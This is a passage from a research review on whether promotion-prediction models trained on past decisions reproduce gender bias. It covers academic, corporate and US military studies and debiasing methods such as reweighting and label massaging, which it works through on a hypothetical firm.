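Few researchers have trained classifiers on promotion records and then checked how the models treat women. The existing studies are weaker evidence than their headline results suggest. One reports the gender gap in its data but not the gap in its models' recommendations. Another found small gaps in models trained on a public dataset that itself has almost no gap. The clearest result comes from a study that added a gap to that same dataset and found that its most accurate model made the gap much wider. Most other work, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* describes it, looks for features that correlate with promotion and doesn't measure gender bias.

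### Italian professors

Ciccarelli, D'Angelo and Stilo (2024), in *Towards a Novel Visual Evaluation of Algorithmic Bias*, trained the kind of classifiers that d'Aloisio and colleagues had planned. The study used records of citations, ranks and gender for 6,587 scholars in mathematics, informatics and engineering, about 70% of them men. Of the 2,428 who were researchers in 2015, 1,664 had become associate professors by 2022 and 137 had become full professors. Of the 2,758 who were associate professors in 2015, 1,201 had become full professors by 2022.

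Ciccarelli and colleagues compared neural networks, logistic regression and other methods for predicting promotion to associate professor and to full professor. They divided the data into ten parts and tested each model on every part after training it on the other nine. They then picked the model with the highest AUC, which measures how well a model ranks promoted people above everyone else. For both promotions, this was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. Its AUC was 0.81 for associate professor and 0.72 for full professor.

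For promotion to associate professor, the model had a higher AUC for men than for women, although the selection-rate ratio was 1.007. Ciccarelli and colleagues conclude that the classifier was unfair in a way the ratio didn't show. But they calculated the ratio from the records, so it describes the universities' decisions, not the model's recommendations. Each AUC covers only one gender, so the AUCs don't show how the model ranked women relative to men. At the example firm, the AUC for each gender was the same whether the model recommended every ready woman or none. The Italian model may have ranked women too low, too high or about right.

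The lower AUC suggests that women's promotions were harder to predict. One likely reason is that the data included fewer than half as many women as men. Ciccarelli and colleagues refer to "the specialized model for males and females", which may mean they trained a separate model for each gender. If so, the women's model was trained on much less data.

For promotion to full professor, the ratio was 0.81, but the AUC was slightly higher for women. That ratio is well above the 0.65 that d'Aloisio and colleagues found for the same step in 2022, probably because the samples differ. Ciccarelli and colleagues included only people who stayed in Italian academia from 2015 to 2022, so their data leave out women who left after failing to get promoted.

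### What DEMV changed

Ciccarelli and colleagues then applied DEMV (Debiaser for Multiple Variables), which edits the records and works with any kind of model. DEMV sorts the records into groups by gender and outcome, and calculates how many people each group would contain if gender and promotion were unrelated. It then deletes random records from groups that are too large and duplicates random records in those that are too small. It can also balance several characteristics at once, such as gender and age.

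The example firm's board promoted 600 of 2,000 people, or 30%. If promotion were unrelated to gender, it would have promoted 300 of the 1,000 men and 300 of the 1,000 women. DEMV would therefore make these changes:

| | In the records | Target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men the board promoted | 400 | 300 | Delete 100 |
| Women the board promoted | 200 | 300 | Duplicate 100 |
| Men the board passed over | 600 | 700 | Duplicate 100 |
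| Women the board passed over | 800 | 700 | Delete 100 |

The ratio in the edited records is 1. DEMV uses no information about readiness, so it adds copies of the records of women the board promoted instead of finding the 300 ready women the board passed over.

The Italian results before and after DEMV were as follows.

| | Associate, before | Associate, after | Full, before | Full, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
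| Selection-rate ratio in the data | 1.007 | 1.001 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Best model | Support vector machine | XGBoost | Support vector machine | Support vector machine |
| AUC of best model | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Gender with the higher AUC | Men | Men | Women | Women |

Both ratios describe the data, so the rise from 0.81 to 0.90 shows that DEMV edited the records as intended, but not that a model trained on the edited records would recommend more women. Ciccarelli and colleagues don't explain why the ratio stopped at 0.90, when complete balancing would bring it to 1.

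They take the equal or higher AUCs after DEMV as a sign of better fairness, especially for promotion to associate professor. But a higher AUC means better predictions, and the model still predicted men's promotions better than women's. DEMV probably wasn't the main reason for the rise from 0.81 to 0.84. The original ratio was so close to 1 that balancing the records by gender would have changed very few of them. The type of model that performed best also changed to XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

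Ciccarelli and colleagues tested the later models on edited data, so their results don't isolate DEMV's effect. To isolate it, they would have needed to train the same model with and without DEMV and test both versions on the same unedited records. They also ran DEMV before dividing the data into ten parts, so copies of the same person's record could end up in both the training and test data. This can make a model look more accurate than it is.

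### A company dataset with almost no gap

Research on company promotions relies heavily on one public dataset, the table of about 54,000 employees mentioned earlier. Ecosyste.ms' *HR-Analytics* traces it to a 2018 competition on Analytics Vidhya, a data science website. According to Baselight's *HR Analytics*, which reproduces the dataset's description, the data come from a large multinational that wanted to speed up promotions to manager and below. The description doesn't name the company or explain how the data were collected, so it is unclear whether these are real personnel records. It also defines the label as "Recommended for promotion", which may not be the same as the final decision.

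*Prediction of Employee Promotion Using Hybrid Sampling Method with Machine Learning Architecture* (Shafie, Ooi and Khaw, 2023) reports that 38,496 of the 54,808 employees are men. Good figures for each gender's promotion rate are harder to find. *HR Promotions*, a student project on GitHub, describes men as 68.6% more likely to be promoted, but that figure is almost certainly men's share of all promotions. In that case, given the overall promotion rate of 8.5%, about 8.3% of men and 9.0% of women were promoted, making women's rate 1.08 times men's. *EDA and predictor for Employee Eligible for Promotion*, another student project on GitHub, also suggests that women had the higher promotion rate.

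A model that copied every decision in this dataset would recommend women for promotion slightly more often than men. The full dataset doesn't seem to contain a gap in promotion rates that disadvantages women, so it can't show whether models inherit one.

The data could still contain label bias. *Gender and Workplace Promotion* (2024) examines the records of over 50,000 employees at an international IT services company, which may or may not be the same data. Women there were more likely than men to be promoted overall, but substantially less likely once the analysis controlled for performance. If the performance measures were accurate, the company was holding women to a higher standard, and this would not show up in the selection-rate ratio.

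The table may also leave out an earlier stage. According to *HR Promotions*, the company first picked candidates based on recommendations and past performance, then trained and assessed them. If the table covers only those candidates, it can't show whether managers nominated women fairly.

### Automated tools on the full dataset

*Designing for Ethical AI*, a doctoral thesis by Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan, used the full dataset to test AutoML tools, which automatically try many models and settings and keep the ones that predict best. A personnel department can therefore use them without a data scientist. Narayanan selected eight tools, two of them from H2O, but gives promotion results for seven, with a single entry for H2O. The gaps below are in percentage points.

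| Tool | Selection-rate difference | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| FLAML | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PyCaret | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| H2O | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| DataRobot | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Dataiku | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| RapidMiner | 0.5 | 15.7 |

Narayanan rates the first five tools as fair. Their gaps are small, but one would expect that from records with nearly equal promotion rates. The two tools with larger gaps both favoured women. RapidMiner recommended about 29% of the women the company had promoted, compared with 13% of the promoted men.

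RapidMiner's selection-rate difference was only half a percentage point, so an auditor who checked only that difference would have missed this. The differences are small partly because the tools recommended so few people. AutoGluon, for instance, recommended about 37% of the people the company promoted. If it recommended few others, it picked only about 3% of all employees. At that level, a half-point difference means that one gender's selection rate is roughly a sixth higher than the other's.

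Narayanan describes the people the company promoted as "deserving" or "qualified", but the dataset doesn't show who deserved promotion. The thesis's predictive parity figures add little because, for several tools, they are almost identical to the true positive rate gaps on this dataset and others, which suggests a calculation error.

Some of the same tools did much worse on a recruitment dataset of 4,000 applicants, in which men had a higher acceptance rate. Among applicants the employer had accepted, PyCaret recommended about 49% of the men but only 27% of the women, and it displayed no warning. This is hiring data and the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that the gaps on the promotion data were small more because of the data than because of any safeguard in the tools.

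### Adding a gap to the data

The dataset had no gap between men and women in positive labels, so Jaramillo, Squires and Togelius created one for *Understanding trade-offs in classifier bias with quality-diversity optimization*. They drew a sample of 4,384 employees, half of them women, in which 65% of the men and 35% of the women had a positive label. They also drew three samples for comparison. One had no gap, one had a similar gap but twice as many men as women, and one favoured young men and older women.

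Quality-diversity optimization looks for many good models that differ in chosen ways, whereas ordinary training produces one model. Jaramillo and colleagues set up a grid with the ratio of women's to men's selection rates along one side and the ratio of younger to older employees' selection rates along the other. Each side ran from 0 to 2 in 30 steps, giving 900 cells.

The search generates weights for a small neural network, runs the network on every record, and calculates its accuracy and its two ratios. The ratios determine which cell the network belongs in. If that cell is empty or holds a less accurate network, the new one goes there. The search then varies the weights at random to produce more networks, gradually favouring the kinds of variation that have filled or improved cells. When the search ends, each occupied cell holds the most accurate network found with that combination of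 ratios, and an employer can see how much accuracy it would give up by choosing a different cell.

Jaramillo and colleagues compared the most accurate network on the whole grid with the most accurate one whose ratios were both between 0.8 and 1.25, a two-sided version of the four-fifths benchmark. The ratios in the table are women's rates divided by men's.

| Sample | Ratio in the records | Most accurate network | Most accurate within the range |
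|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 1 | 65.5% accurate, ratio 1.27 | 64.4% accurate, ratio 0.84 |
| Gap favouring men | 0.54 | 68.8% accurate, ratio 0.24 | 64.8% accurate, ratio 0.83 |
| Gap favouring men, twice as many men | 0.52 | 68.9% accurate, ratio 0.26 | 64.6% accurate, ratio 0.82 |
| Young men and older women favoured | 1 | 66.6% accurate, ratio 0.82 | 65.9% accurate, ratio 0.93 |

In the main sample, the ratio fell from 0.54 in the records to 0.24 in the most accurate network's recommendations. If that network recommended half the sample, it picked about 81% of the men and 19% of the women. The threshold widened the gap in the same way for the example firm's model that included gender, where the ratio fell from 0.5 to 0.

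In this sample, a rule that recommended every man and no women would have been right 65% of the time, only four points less often than the best network. The features include gender, so the networks could probably use it directly. The best network within the range was 64.8% accurate, about the same as the networks for the sample with no gap, where gender alone did not help predict the label. So the four points of accuracy lost by staying within the range seem to be roughly what gender had contributed.

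Whether an employer should mind losing those four points depends on why women have fewer positive labels. Here the gap came from the sampling, because Jaramillo and colleagues kept the original labels but chose more men with positive labels and more women with negative ones. If those labels were accurate, the sample resembles the firm where 500 men but only 250 women are ready for promotion, not the example firm. The experiment shows that a model can exaggerate a gap in its training records, but not how well the search would correct label bias, because nobody knows which of these employees merited promotion.

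The accuracy figures are also less reliable than usual. Jaramillo and colleagues scored every network on the whole sample without holding out any records, so the search favoured networks that happened to fit those people. A four-point difference across 4,384 people is probably too large to be due to chance, but the one-point difference in the sample with no gap might well be due to chance.

The records in that sample had equal promotion rates for men and women, yet the most accurate network recommended women 27% more often than men. Women may have had better ratings or training scores than men with the same label, which would fit the pattern in *Gender and Workplace Promotion*. But the network within the range favoured men and was almost as accurate, so the 1.27 ratio may mean very little. An employer that keeps only the most accurate model may never find out that models with similar accuracy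 can treat women quite differently.

The grid can also miss gaps between smaller groups. In the last sample, about two-thirds of young men and older women had positive labels, compared with a third of young women and older men. The best network within the range had a ratio of 0.93 for gender and 1.06 for age. Both ratios are close to 1, but neither measures how often the network recommended young women. The search would need a separate measure for each combination of gender and age to detect that gap.

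### Studies that only predict promotion

Other researchers have focused on accuracy, often using the same public dataset. *Forecasting Employees' Promotion Based on the Personal Indicators* reports 94% accuracy with XGBoost. If the model was tested on the dataset's original mix of promoted and unpromoted employees, that is only slightly better than the 91.5% accuracy of recommending nobody.

Benabou and Touhami (2026), in *Optimizing employee promotion predictions using machine learning*, report 96.2% on a dataset with the same number of records. They used SMOTE, a method that creates artificial records of promoted people by blending the features of real ones, and suggest that it contributes to "fairer evaluations". SMOTE evens out the numbers of promoted and unpromoted people but doesn't equalize the promotion rates of men and women, so it does not remedy gender bias. Benabou and Touhami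 leave demographic factors to future research.

In *Optimizing Human Resource Decisions*, Abdulrahim (2025) built models for public-sector promotions and found that they predicted equally well for men and women. This result is hard to interpret without knowing the promotion rate for each gender. The models were also not very good at finding the people who got promoted. The better one had an F1 score of 0.49, where a perfect model scores 1. F1 combines the true positive rate with the share of recommended people whom the employer promoted.

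*RAWLSNET* (2021) uses a synthetic personnel dataset from IBM to model gender bias in promotion. It labels each employee by whether the time since their last promotion is above or below the median. The original data had only slight differences between men and women with the same education, and the method removed them. This may be a useful test of the method, but it isn't evidence about real promotion boards.

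*Prediction of Employee Promotion Based on Personal Basic Features and Post Features* (2018) used the largest set of company records in this research, from a Chinese state-owned enterprise. According to Shafie and colleagues, the study covered 77,218 employees, and the best of six methods, a random forest, was 90.2% accurate. Gender was one of the inputs, but information about employees' positions had more influence than personal characteristics such as gender and education.

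It would be a mistake to conclude that gender made little difference. The study ranked features by Gini importance, which measures how much each feature helps a model's decision trees to separate promoted people from the rest. Suppose a decision tree for the example firm splits people first by whether they passed the internal course and then by gender. The impurity of a group in which a share p has a positive label is

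impurity = 2p(1 − p)

The impurity is 0.42 for the whole firm, where p is 0.3. Splitting by the course lowers the average to 0.24, and then splitting those who passed by gender lowers it to 0.20. Gender accounts for only 0.04 of the total reduction of 0.22, or 18%. Yet with a threshold of 0.5, this tree recommends every ready man and no women.

A model can be biased even if gender has no importance in it, for example when the board simply follows biased ratings. In the Chinese data, years of work and number of positions, two of the most important features, may carry some information about gender, because people who take long breaks have less time to accumulate either. Shafie and colleagues ranked gender ninth of 12 features in the public dataset by two methods, which is similarly weak evidence of fairness. Comparing the models' recommendations for men and women would be much more informative,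 and this is possible because both datasets record gender.

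## What have armed forces found when training models on promotion board decisions?

The US armed forces have trained models to predict promotion boards' decisions, and the Army uses a similar model to screen officers for command. They have published very little about how these models treat women. Studies of the boards and personnel records behind the models offer more evidence, and suggest that an officer's career history can reveal a good deal about their gender even when the training data exclude it.

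### Large archives and standard forms

A military promotion board is a panel of senior officers that reads the files of everyone eligible for a given rank and picks the strongest. The services hold these boards regularly, so they have large archives of decisions made in much the same way. In *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense*, Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues (2023) cite the military's well-kept data as one reason automation is attractive and often feasible.

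The files are also unusually uniform. According to DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations*, Army board members look mainly at three parts of an officer's evaluation report. These are a short narrative by the senior rater, which usually follows a rigid structure, and two boxes in which the rater and the senior rater grade the officer. A senior rater can put no more than 49% of officers in the top category, and raters face a similar limit.

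The limit makes top grades more informative because raters can't give them to everyone, but it doesn't ensure that the grades are fair. A senior rater assessing 80 men and 20 women could give 49 top grades to men and none to women without breaking the rule.

### RAND's Personnel Records Scoring System

RAND, a non-profit research institute, runs a research centre for the US Air Force. *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Improve Air Force Talent Management?* (Schulker, Lim and colleagues, 2021) explores a way to score officers from the text of their performance reports. *The Personnel Records Scoring System* (Schulker, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system, PReSS, which used performance reports to predict promotion to lieutenant colonel and colonel, and the scores given by boards that select officers for further education.

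The simplest PReSS models split the reports into individual terms. Each x is 1 if an officer's record contains a given term and 0 if it doesn't, and a linear model weights the terms much as logistic regression weights other features. Schulker and colleagues also propose using the models to produce summaries for decision-makers, highlighting the statements that most help or hurt an officer's case.

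These word-based models predicted about as well as deep learning, which uses large neural networks to process text. Such simple models were probably enough because the reports use constrained language. RAND's summary of the work describes their accuracy as high but gives no figures.

Anyone can read the weights of a simple model, so an analyst could list the terms that appear more often in men's reports and calculate how much they add to men's scores. Schulker and colleagues found that the most influential terms matched statements that expert raters would recognise as important. This suggests that the models learned what boards look for, but not that boards treated men and women alike. If raters were slower to write "ready now" about women, the phrase could still get a large positive weight that any manager would find sensible, and the model would reproduce the bias just as it would with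 biased ratings.

*Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System for Air Force Active-Duty Officers* (Hyde, Lim and colleagues, October 2025) extended PReSS to senior enlisted personnel and added administrative data to the text. Models could predict careers from either source alone, but those that combined the two did best. The new version was more accurate than the old one under stricter tests, and Hyde and colleagues recommend that the Air Force put it into regular use.

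They also describe PReSS as an objective benchmark for raters' decisions. It is consistent, but it depends on past boards' decisions. If earlier boards had overlooked strong female candidates, a rater who recognised such candidates would disagree with the benchmark and so seem mistaken.

RAND also tested models of officer promotion boards for safety in *Safe Use of Machine Learning for Air Force Human Resource Management*. Schulker, Walsh and colleagues (2024) summarise the series in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management*. They define a safe system as accurate, fair and explainable, and advise the Air Force to start with limited uses before giving models more influence or applying them to more important decisions. However, RAND's public summaries of PReSS and of the safety tests contain no fairness results by gender.

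The Air Force's promotion decisions may contain only a small overall gender gap for PReSS to learn. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that between fiscal years 2016 and 2020, the service promoted white women at or above the overall rate at most of the ranks examined. But Asian American women were underrepresented in most officer promotions, and Black women in several enlisted ones. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that white women's better results had hidden some of these disparities. An audit of PReSS that compared all women with all men could also miss disparities affecting Asian American and Black women.

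### The Army's AutoCSL

In 2023, the US Army began using a trained model, AutoCSL, to score the files of officers who want to command a battalion. The Army invites those with the strongest files to a further round of assessments and interviews. Battalion command is an appointment rather than a promotion, but the screening works much like a promotion board's.

Major Tom Malejko's team at Army Human Resources Command trained a random forest on about 300,000 past evaluations. The model uses the senior rater's narrative and the two boxes to predict the score a human reviewer would give the evaluation, so its label is a score rather than a yes-or-no decision. The team chose this method because it was almost as accurate as more complex models and easier to explain.

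AutoCSL's score was within half a point of the human score for 96.4% of evaluations. It produced the invitation list in under 18 hours, compared with up to eight weeks for a human board. Army leaders then made a little over a dozen substitutions.

The 96.4% figure doesn't show whether the model is fair to women. Suppose women had 200 of every 1,000 evaluations. If all 36 larger errors were in women's evaluations, the model would make these errors on 18% of women's evaluations and none of men's. A model that scored every woman 0.4 points below the human reviewer's score would also count as accurate, even though a 0.4-point difference could easily keep someone from being invited.

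The team withheld gender, race and branch (the officer's part of the Army, such as infantry) from training, but kept the data so that analysts could check for bias afterwards. This is sensible, because analysts can't check for gender bias without knowing which scores belong to women. Malejko and Colonel Kristin Saling, who led the unit responsible, described these checks to DefenseScoop but gave no error rates by gender.

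Saling said that the files of women and minorities scored lower than those of white men. She pointed out that white men more often served in infantry and armour, which include some of the most prestigious command positions. The Army had not yet studied how much of the difference this explained. Comparing men and women within each branch would be a good start, but it would miss any disadvantage caused by women having less access to the combat branches.

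Senft, a West Point cadet who examined Army evaluation reports, found that men and women received similar objective ratings and that raters described their success in many of the same words. This is hard to reconcile with a large gap in file scores, unless Senft's officers differed in rank or branch from those AutoCSL scores, or small differences in wording greatly affect the scores. Breaking down AutoCSL's scores by narrative and box might resolve the discrepancy.

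Saling also said that the model sometimes scored an evaluation more fairly than a harsh reviewer had. That is plausible, because training on many reviewers' scores averages out individual quirks, though it can't remove a bias that most of the reviewers share.

One of the algorithm's failures shows how a model can disadvantage a group without being given group membership as an input. Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process* reports that one year the algorithm left military intelligence officers off the invitation list because of the wording in their evaluations. The Army had to add more than 30 officers by hand. The team had excluded officers' branch from the training data, at least in the version Malejko described, but the language of the evaluations differed between branches. Gendered differences in wording could have the same effect.

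Major General Hope Rampy, who heads Army Human Resources Command, said that retraining had improved the algorithm, and MeriTalk reports that it wrongly excludes fewer than five officers a year. That figure includes only the omissions that somebody noticed. Each branch reviews the list and can nominate its own officers, so a shortage of intelligence officers is easy to spot, but nobody seems to be responsible for checking whether women have been wrongly excluded.

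### Eligibility checks and trained models

The Army announced in October 2025 that it was testing automated screening for enlisted promotion boards. These boards score thousands of files, including those of many soldiers with no realistic chance of promotion. The Army hopes to remove such files early so that board members can spend longer on the rest.

News reports describe two kinds of screening. MeriTalk describes a check of whether soldiers have the required schooling or command experience, and Task & Purpose also mentions an algorithm that scores evaluation reports. An eligibility check applies a written rule and doesn't learn from past decisions. If the example firm required only that people pass its internal course, 500 men and 500 women would get through, however biased the board had been. A rule can still disadvantage women, for instance by requiring experience in jobs that were once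 closed to them, but anybody can read the rule and challenge it, whereas a trained scoring model can pick up a bias that nobody wrote down.

Malejko said that the scoring ignores branch, rank and any sign of ethnicity in a soldier's name, because some of these may correlate with scores. He didn't mention gender. The omission of the intelligence officers suggests that the Army can't rely only on leaving out inputs.

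A screen can make a biased process worse even if the board still makes every promotion decision and, as officials stress, people can override the computer at every step. Suppose the example firm used the model with the proxy to choose which files the board sees. The board would see 450 ready men and 250 ready women. If it promoted 80% of these men and 40% of these women, as it did before, it would promote 360 men and 100 women. The selection-rate ratio would fall from 0.5 to 0.28. With a threshold of 0.3, the screen would remove only unready people and the ratio would stay at 0.5. A screen that removes only the weakest candidates is therefore much safer than one that also removes borderline cases.

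The Army says it needs further authority from Congress before it can extend the screening to officer promotions. Officer boards already have some room to use software. Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues (2023) examine what machine learning might add to the board process in *Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that advises the Pentagon. In one of its fictional case studies, the paper notes that official policy since 2013 has let boards consider automated summaries of an officer's record.

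Chief Master Sergeant David Wolfe, the Air Force's senior enlisted leader, said in May 2026 that the service was experimenting with AI for screening and ranking in promotion boards. Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026) quotes him as saying that the service is "not letting AI pick" officers, but automating background work so that files are easier for people to assess. Ranking candidates, unlike sorting documents, could influence whom the board chooses. Wolfe didn't say whether the software had learned from past board decisions or whether anyone had tested it for gender bias. The Air Force's personnel centre had issued no formal statement on the experiment, according to MyBaseGuide's *The Air Force is Testing AI for Promotion Boards*.

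The Navy is expanding a pilot program that recommends sailors' next jobs. This isn't a promotion model, but it could affect later promotions if it steers men and women towards different posts and promotion boards value some posts more than others.

### Career history in the Navy

*Explaining Differences in Predicted O-5 Promotion Outcomes by Race/Ethnicity and Sex* (Lockwood, King and Augustine, 2020) is the most informative military study on gender bias. The researchers, also at IDA, used the records of 45,006 Navy officers from 2001 to 2019 to train a tree-based model to predict whether officers in their tenth year of service would reach the rank of commander within four years. Women of every racial group are less likely than white men to advance to the next grade, and the Navy wanted to know which features of their careers were associated with the difference.

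Lockwood and colleagues left sex and race out of the model, then used SHAP to divide each person's score among the features. SHAP starts from the average score and calculates how much the score changes as each feature becomes known. Because that change can depend on which features are already known, SHAP averages it over every order in which the features could be revealed.

The example firm's model with the proxy uses only the internal course and career breaks. Its average score is 0.3, and a ready woman who has taken a break scores 0.467.

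| | If revealed first | If revealed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career break | 0.3 to 0.233, or −0.067 | 0.6 to 0.467, or −0.133 | −0.10 |
| Passed the course | 0.3 to 0.6, or +0.30 | 0.233 to 0.467, or +0.233 | +0.267 |

SHAP would show that the career break lowered her score by 0.10, even though the board ignored career breaks. This correctly describes how the model works, but someone who took it as an account of the board's reasoning would wrongly conclude that the board had penalized her for the break.

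In the Navy model, the most influential feature was an officer's subspecialty, an area of specialised knowledge or training. It mattered for every group, but especially for women and minorities. About half of the 23 broad subspecialties consisted almost entirely of white men, so subspecialty can easily act as a proxy for sex and race. Lockwood and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave testing it to later work.

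Among the more mixed subspecialties, regional security studies, information sciences and oceanography raised the predicted chances of women and minorities relative to white men. Nuclear and systems engineering especially helped white men. The strongest predictors of promotion all concerned naval service rather than family life, so an auditor who looked only for obviously personal features would find little to remove.

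Subspecialty may also reflect skills that the Navy needs in its commanders, but the study only measures correlations, so it can't show how much of subspecialty's influence comes from these skills. Its labels also reflect board decisions only indirectly, because the data did not record promotions and the researchers inferred them from whether an officer reached the rank. An officer who never reached it may have left before a board could consider them.

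### Hiding photographs and names

The services have also tried to make boards fairer by hiding candidates' identities. In 2020, the Pentagon ordered them to stop showing photographs to promotion boards, and the Army also removed names and most other identifying details.

Eliezer, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Removing Demographic Indicators from Military Selection Boards*, examined several such changes for IDA. The Navy had removed photographs in 2005 and again in 2016, the Army removed them in 2020, and the Air Force had removed a marker of minority status in 2002. The researchers compared changes in promotion rates for minority officers and other officers after each policy, allowing for existing trends, and found no significant effect. Officers with names typical of a minority group had lower promotion rates, but the difference was no longer significant after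 controlling for factors including officers' actual race and socio-economic background.

RAND reached a more hopeful conclusion about the Army. According to Military Times' *Ditching promotion file photos may have helped minorities, report says* (2023), its early research found that the gap between white and minority officers narrowed after the change, mainly for promotion to major. That evidence covers only two years and could reflect other changes over the same period. IDA's comparison accounts for such changes better, but it had little data from after the Army's change, and its non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

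Both sets of results concern race and ethnicity, so they provide little evidence about whether hiding gender helps women. However, Eliezer and colleagues point out that even without names and pronouns, a board could infer that an officer is a man from a combat role he held when the service barred women from it. A model could learn from the same clue.

Eliezer and colleagues advise against removing names and pronouns from board files, partly because it would mean editing millions of records by hand. Software could probably do this more cheaply for a model's training data, where an occasional mistake matters less. But removing these details would not correct the old labels, which come from boards that saw the photographs and names.

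Eliezer and colleagues also held 76 interview sessions with 131 people who had served on boards or helped to run them. Most thought the boards were fair and that disparities began earlier, with unequal access to important jobs and unfair evaluations. Board members have an interest in defending boards, but evidence from the retailer described earlier also suggests that disparities arise in the ratings used for promotion decisions. If the interviewees are right, removing names from the final file would not help much because the file would already reflect those disparities, and a model trained on the same evaluations would have the same problem.

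### Is a model easier to correct than a board?

In their work for RAND, Cabreros and colleagues accept that models trained on biased decisions may repeat the bias. They still think the military should consider using models to assist boards, because analysts can audit and constrain a model more easily than a group of people.

A model is easier to test than a promotion board. An analyst can run thousands of old files through it, change one entry or move the threshold, and see who would gain or lose before the model affects anyone's career. Repeating this with a board would take weeks, and members might remember the files or behave differently because they knew they were being tested. They may also be unable to say how much a particular fact influenced them.

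RAND built a software tool to help developers compare the effects of different corrections. Cabreros and colleagues demonstrated it on a hypothetical promotion model, using simulated data and comparing racial groups. This shows how an audit could work but provides no evidence about bias against women in a real military model.

Testing a model repeatedly doesn't provide a fair standard to test it against. Cabreros and colleagues interpret the military's commitment to merit as requiring equal true positive rates, but warn that this measure works only if past promotions are worth copying. If boards held women to a higher standard than men, a model with equal true positive rates would preserve that difference.

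Outsiders can also audit a board's results, as IDA did, by comparing promotion rates over many years. A model helps analysts more by letting them try corrections quickly than by letting them detect a gap. Correcting the model may not be enough if people make the final choice. At the example firm, a screen that sent the board every ready person and nobody else would treat men and women equally, but the same board would still promote 400 men and 200 women.

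## Do reweighting the records and correcting the labels remove the bias?

Reweighting and label correction change the training data but not the training method. At the example firm, both can make a model recommend ready men and ready women equally often, and some versions also rank them equally. But each method relies on an assumption about how the board erred, and promotion records rarely contain enough information to check that assumption.

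### Reweighting

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each record a weight based on the person's gender and recorded label:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its gender and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. At the example firm, half of the employees are women and the board promoted 30% of all employees, so promoted women would make up 15% of the records if gender and promotion were unrelated. They actually make up 10%, so each of their records gets a weight of 0.15/0.10 = 1.5.

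| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted men | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |
| Promoted women | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Unpromoted men | 600 | 1.167 | 700 |
| Unpromoted women | 800 | 0.875 | 700 |

Training multiplies each record's loss by its weight, so an error about a promoted woman costs twice as much as the same error about a promoted man. The best score for people with identical features is now the weighted share that the board promoted. For a model that uses gender, the scores of ready people are

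men: (400 × 0.75) / (400 × 0.75 + 100 × 1.167) = 0.72

women: (200 × 1.5) / (200 × 1.5 + 300 × 0.875) = 0.533

Without weights, these scores were 0.8 and 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, the model now recommends every ready person, and the selection-rate ratio rises from 0 to 1. But ready men still score higher than ready women, so if the firm fills 600 posts by rank, 500 go to men and 100 to women, as before.

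The gap remains because the formula equalises promotion rates among all 2,000 employees, including the unready half, whom the board rightly passed over. Including them makes the measured gap smaller. Men's odds of promotion are 2.67 times women's among all employees (400/600 compared with 200/800), but 6 times women's among ready employees (400/100 compared with 200/300). The weights cancel only a factor of 2.67, so ready men still have 2.25 times the odds of ready women.

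Reweighting has a similar effect on the model that leaves out gender but includes career breaks. The score of ready people who have taken a break rises from 0.467 to 0.557, and the score of ready people without a break falls from 0.657 to 0.64. Everyone who is ready now clears the threshold, but with 600 posts to fill by rank, the ratio stays at 0.556.

Reweighting has no effect if one feature fully accounts for the board's decisions. In the version of the firm where the board follows biased ratings, the weighted share promoted is still 100% for people with a high rating and 0% for people with a low one, so the model still picks 400 men and 200 women.

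For training methods that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders suggest duplicating and deleting random records instead, as DEMV did with the Italian academic records. On average, this would leave the same gap as weighting.

### Relabelling borderline cases

Kamiran and Calders also propose "massaging" the records, which means changing some of the labels. The number of women to relabel as promoted, and of men to relabel as not promoted, is

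M = selection-rate difference × women × men / everyone

For the example firm, this is 0.2 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 100. An analyst trains an ordinary model on the original records to decide which labels to change. Massaging then relabels the 100 unpromoted women with the highest scores as promoted, and the 100 promoted men with the lowest scores as not promoted. The reasoning is that prejudice is most likely to have changed the board's decision in close cases.

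Correcting the labels works well at the example firm. The ordinary model gives ready women a score of 0.4 and unready women a score of 0, so all 100 women the method relabels are ready. The new labels show 300 promotions for each gender, and a model trained on them gives every ready person a score of 0.6. If the firm fills 600 posts and breaks ties by lottery, men and women get about 300 each.

However, all 100 of the demoted men were ready too, so the records still contain 400 wrong labels. Massaging has removed the label bias by dividing the errors equally between men and women, with 200 each.

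Preferential sampling, another of Kamiran and Calders' methods, produces the same scores without changing any labels. It duplicates and deletes borderline records instead of random ones. At the example firm, the deleted records would include those of 100 ready women the board passed over, and the duplicated records those of 100 ready men it passed over. Ready men and women would again both score 0.6.

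Massaging and preferential sampling work only as well as the model that finds the borderline cases. Where the board follows biased ratings, all 800 unpromoted women have low ratings and a score of 0, so massaging would have to choose 100 of them arbitrarily to relabel as promoted. Only about 38 of those 100 would be ready for promotion.

Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on several datasets, including census records of 48,842 Americans, which they used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of men who did was 19.45 percentage points higher than the share of women. A decision tree trained on the original data had a gap of 16.48 points in its predictions, and deleting gender made almost no difference. Preferential sampling reduced the gap to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell only from 86.05% to 84.3%. Reweighting generally did somewhat worse than massaging and preferential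 sampling.

These labels record what people earned, though, not whether somebody judged them fairly. The experiment is good evidence that the methods can shrink a gap with little loss of accuracy, but not that they find the people who deserved a different label.

### Weights that stand in for new labels

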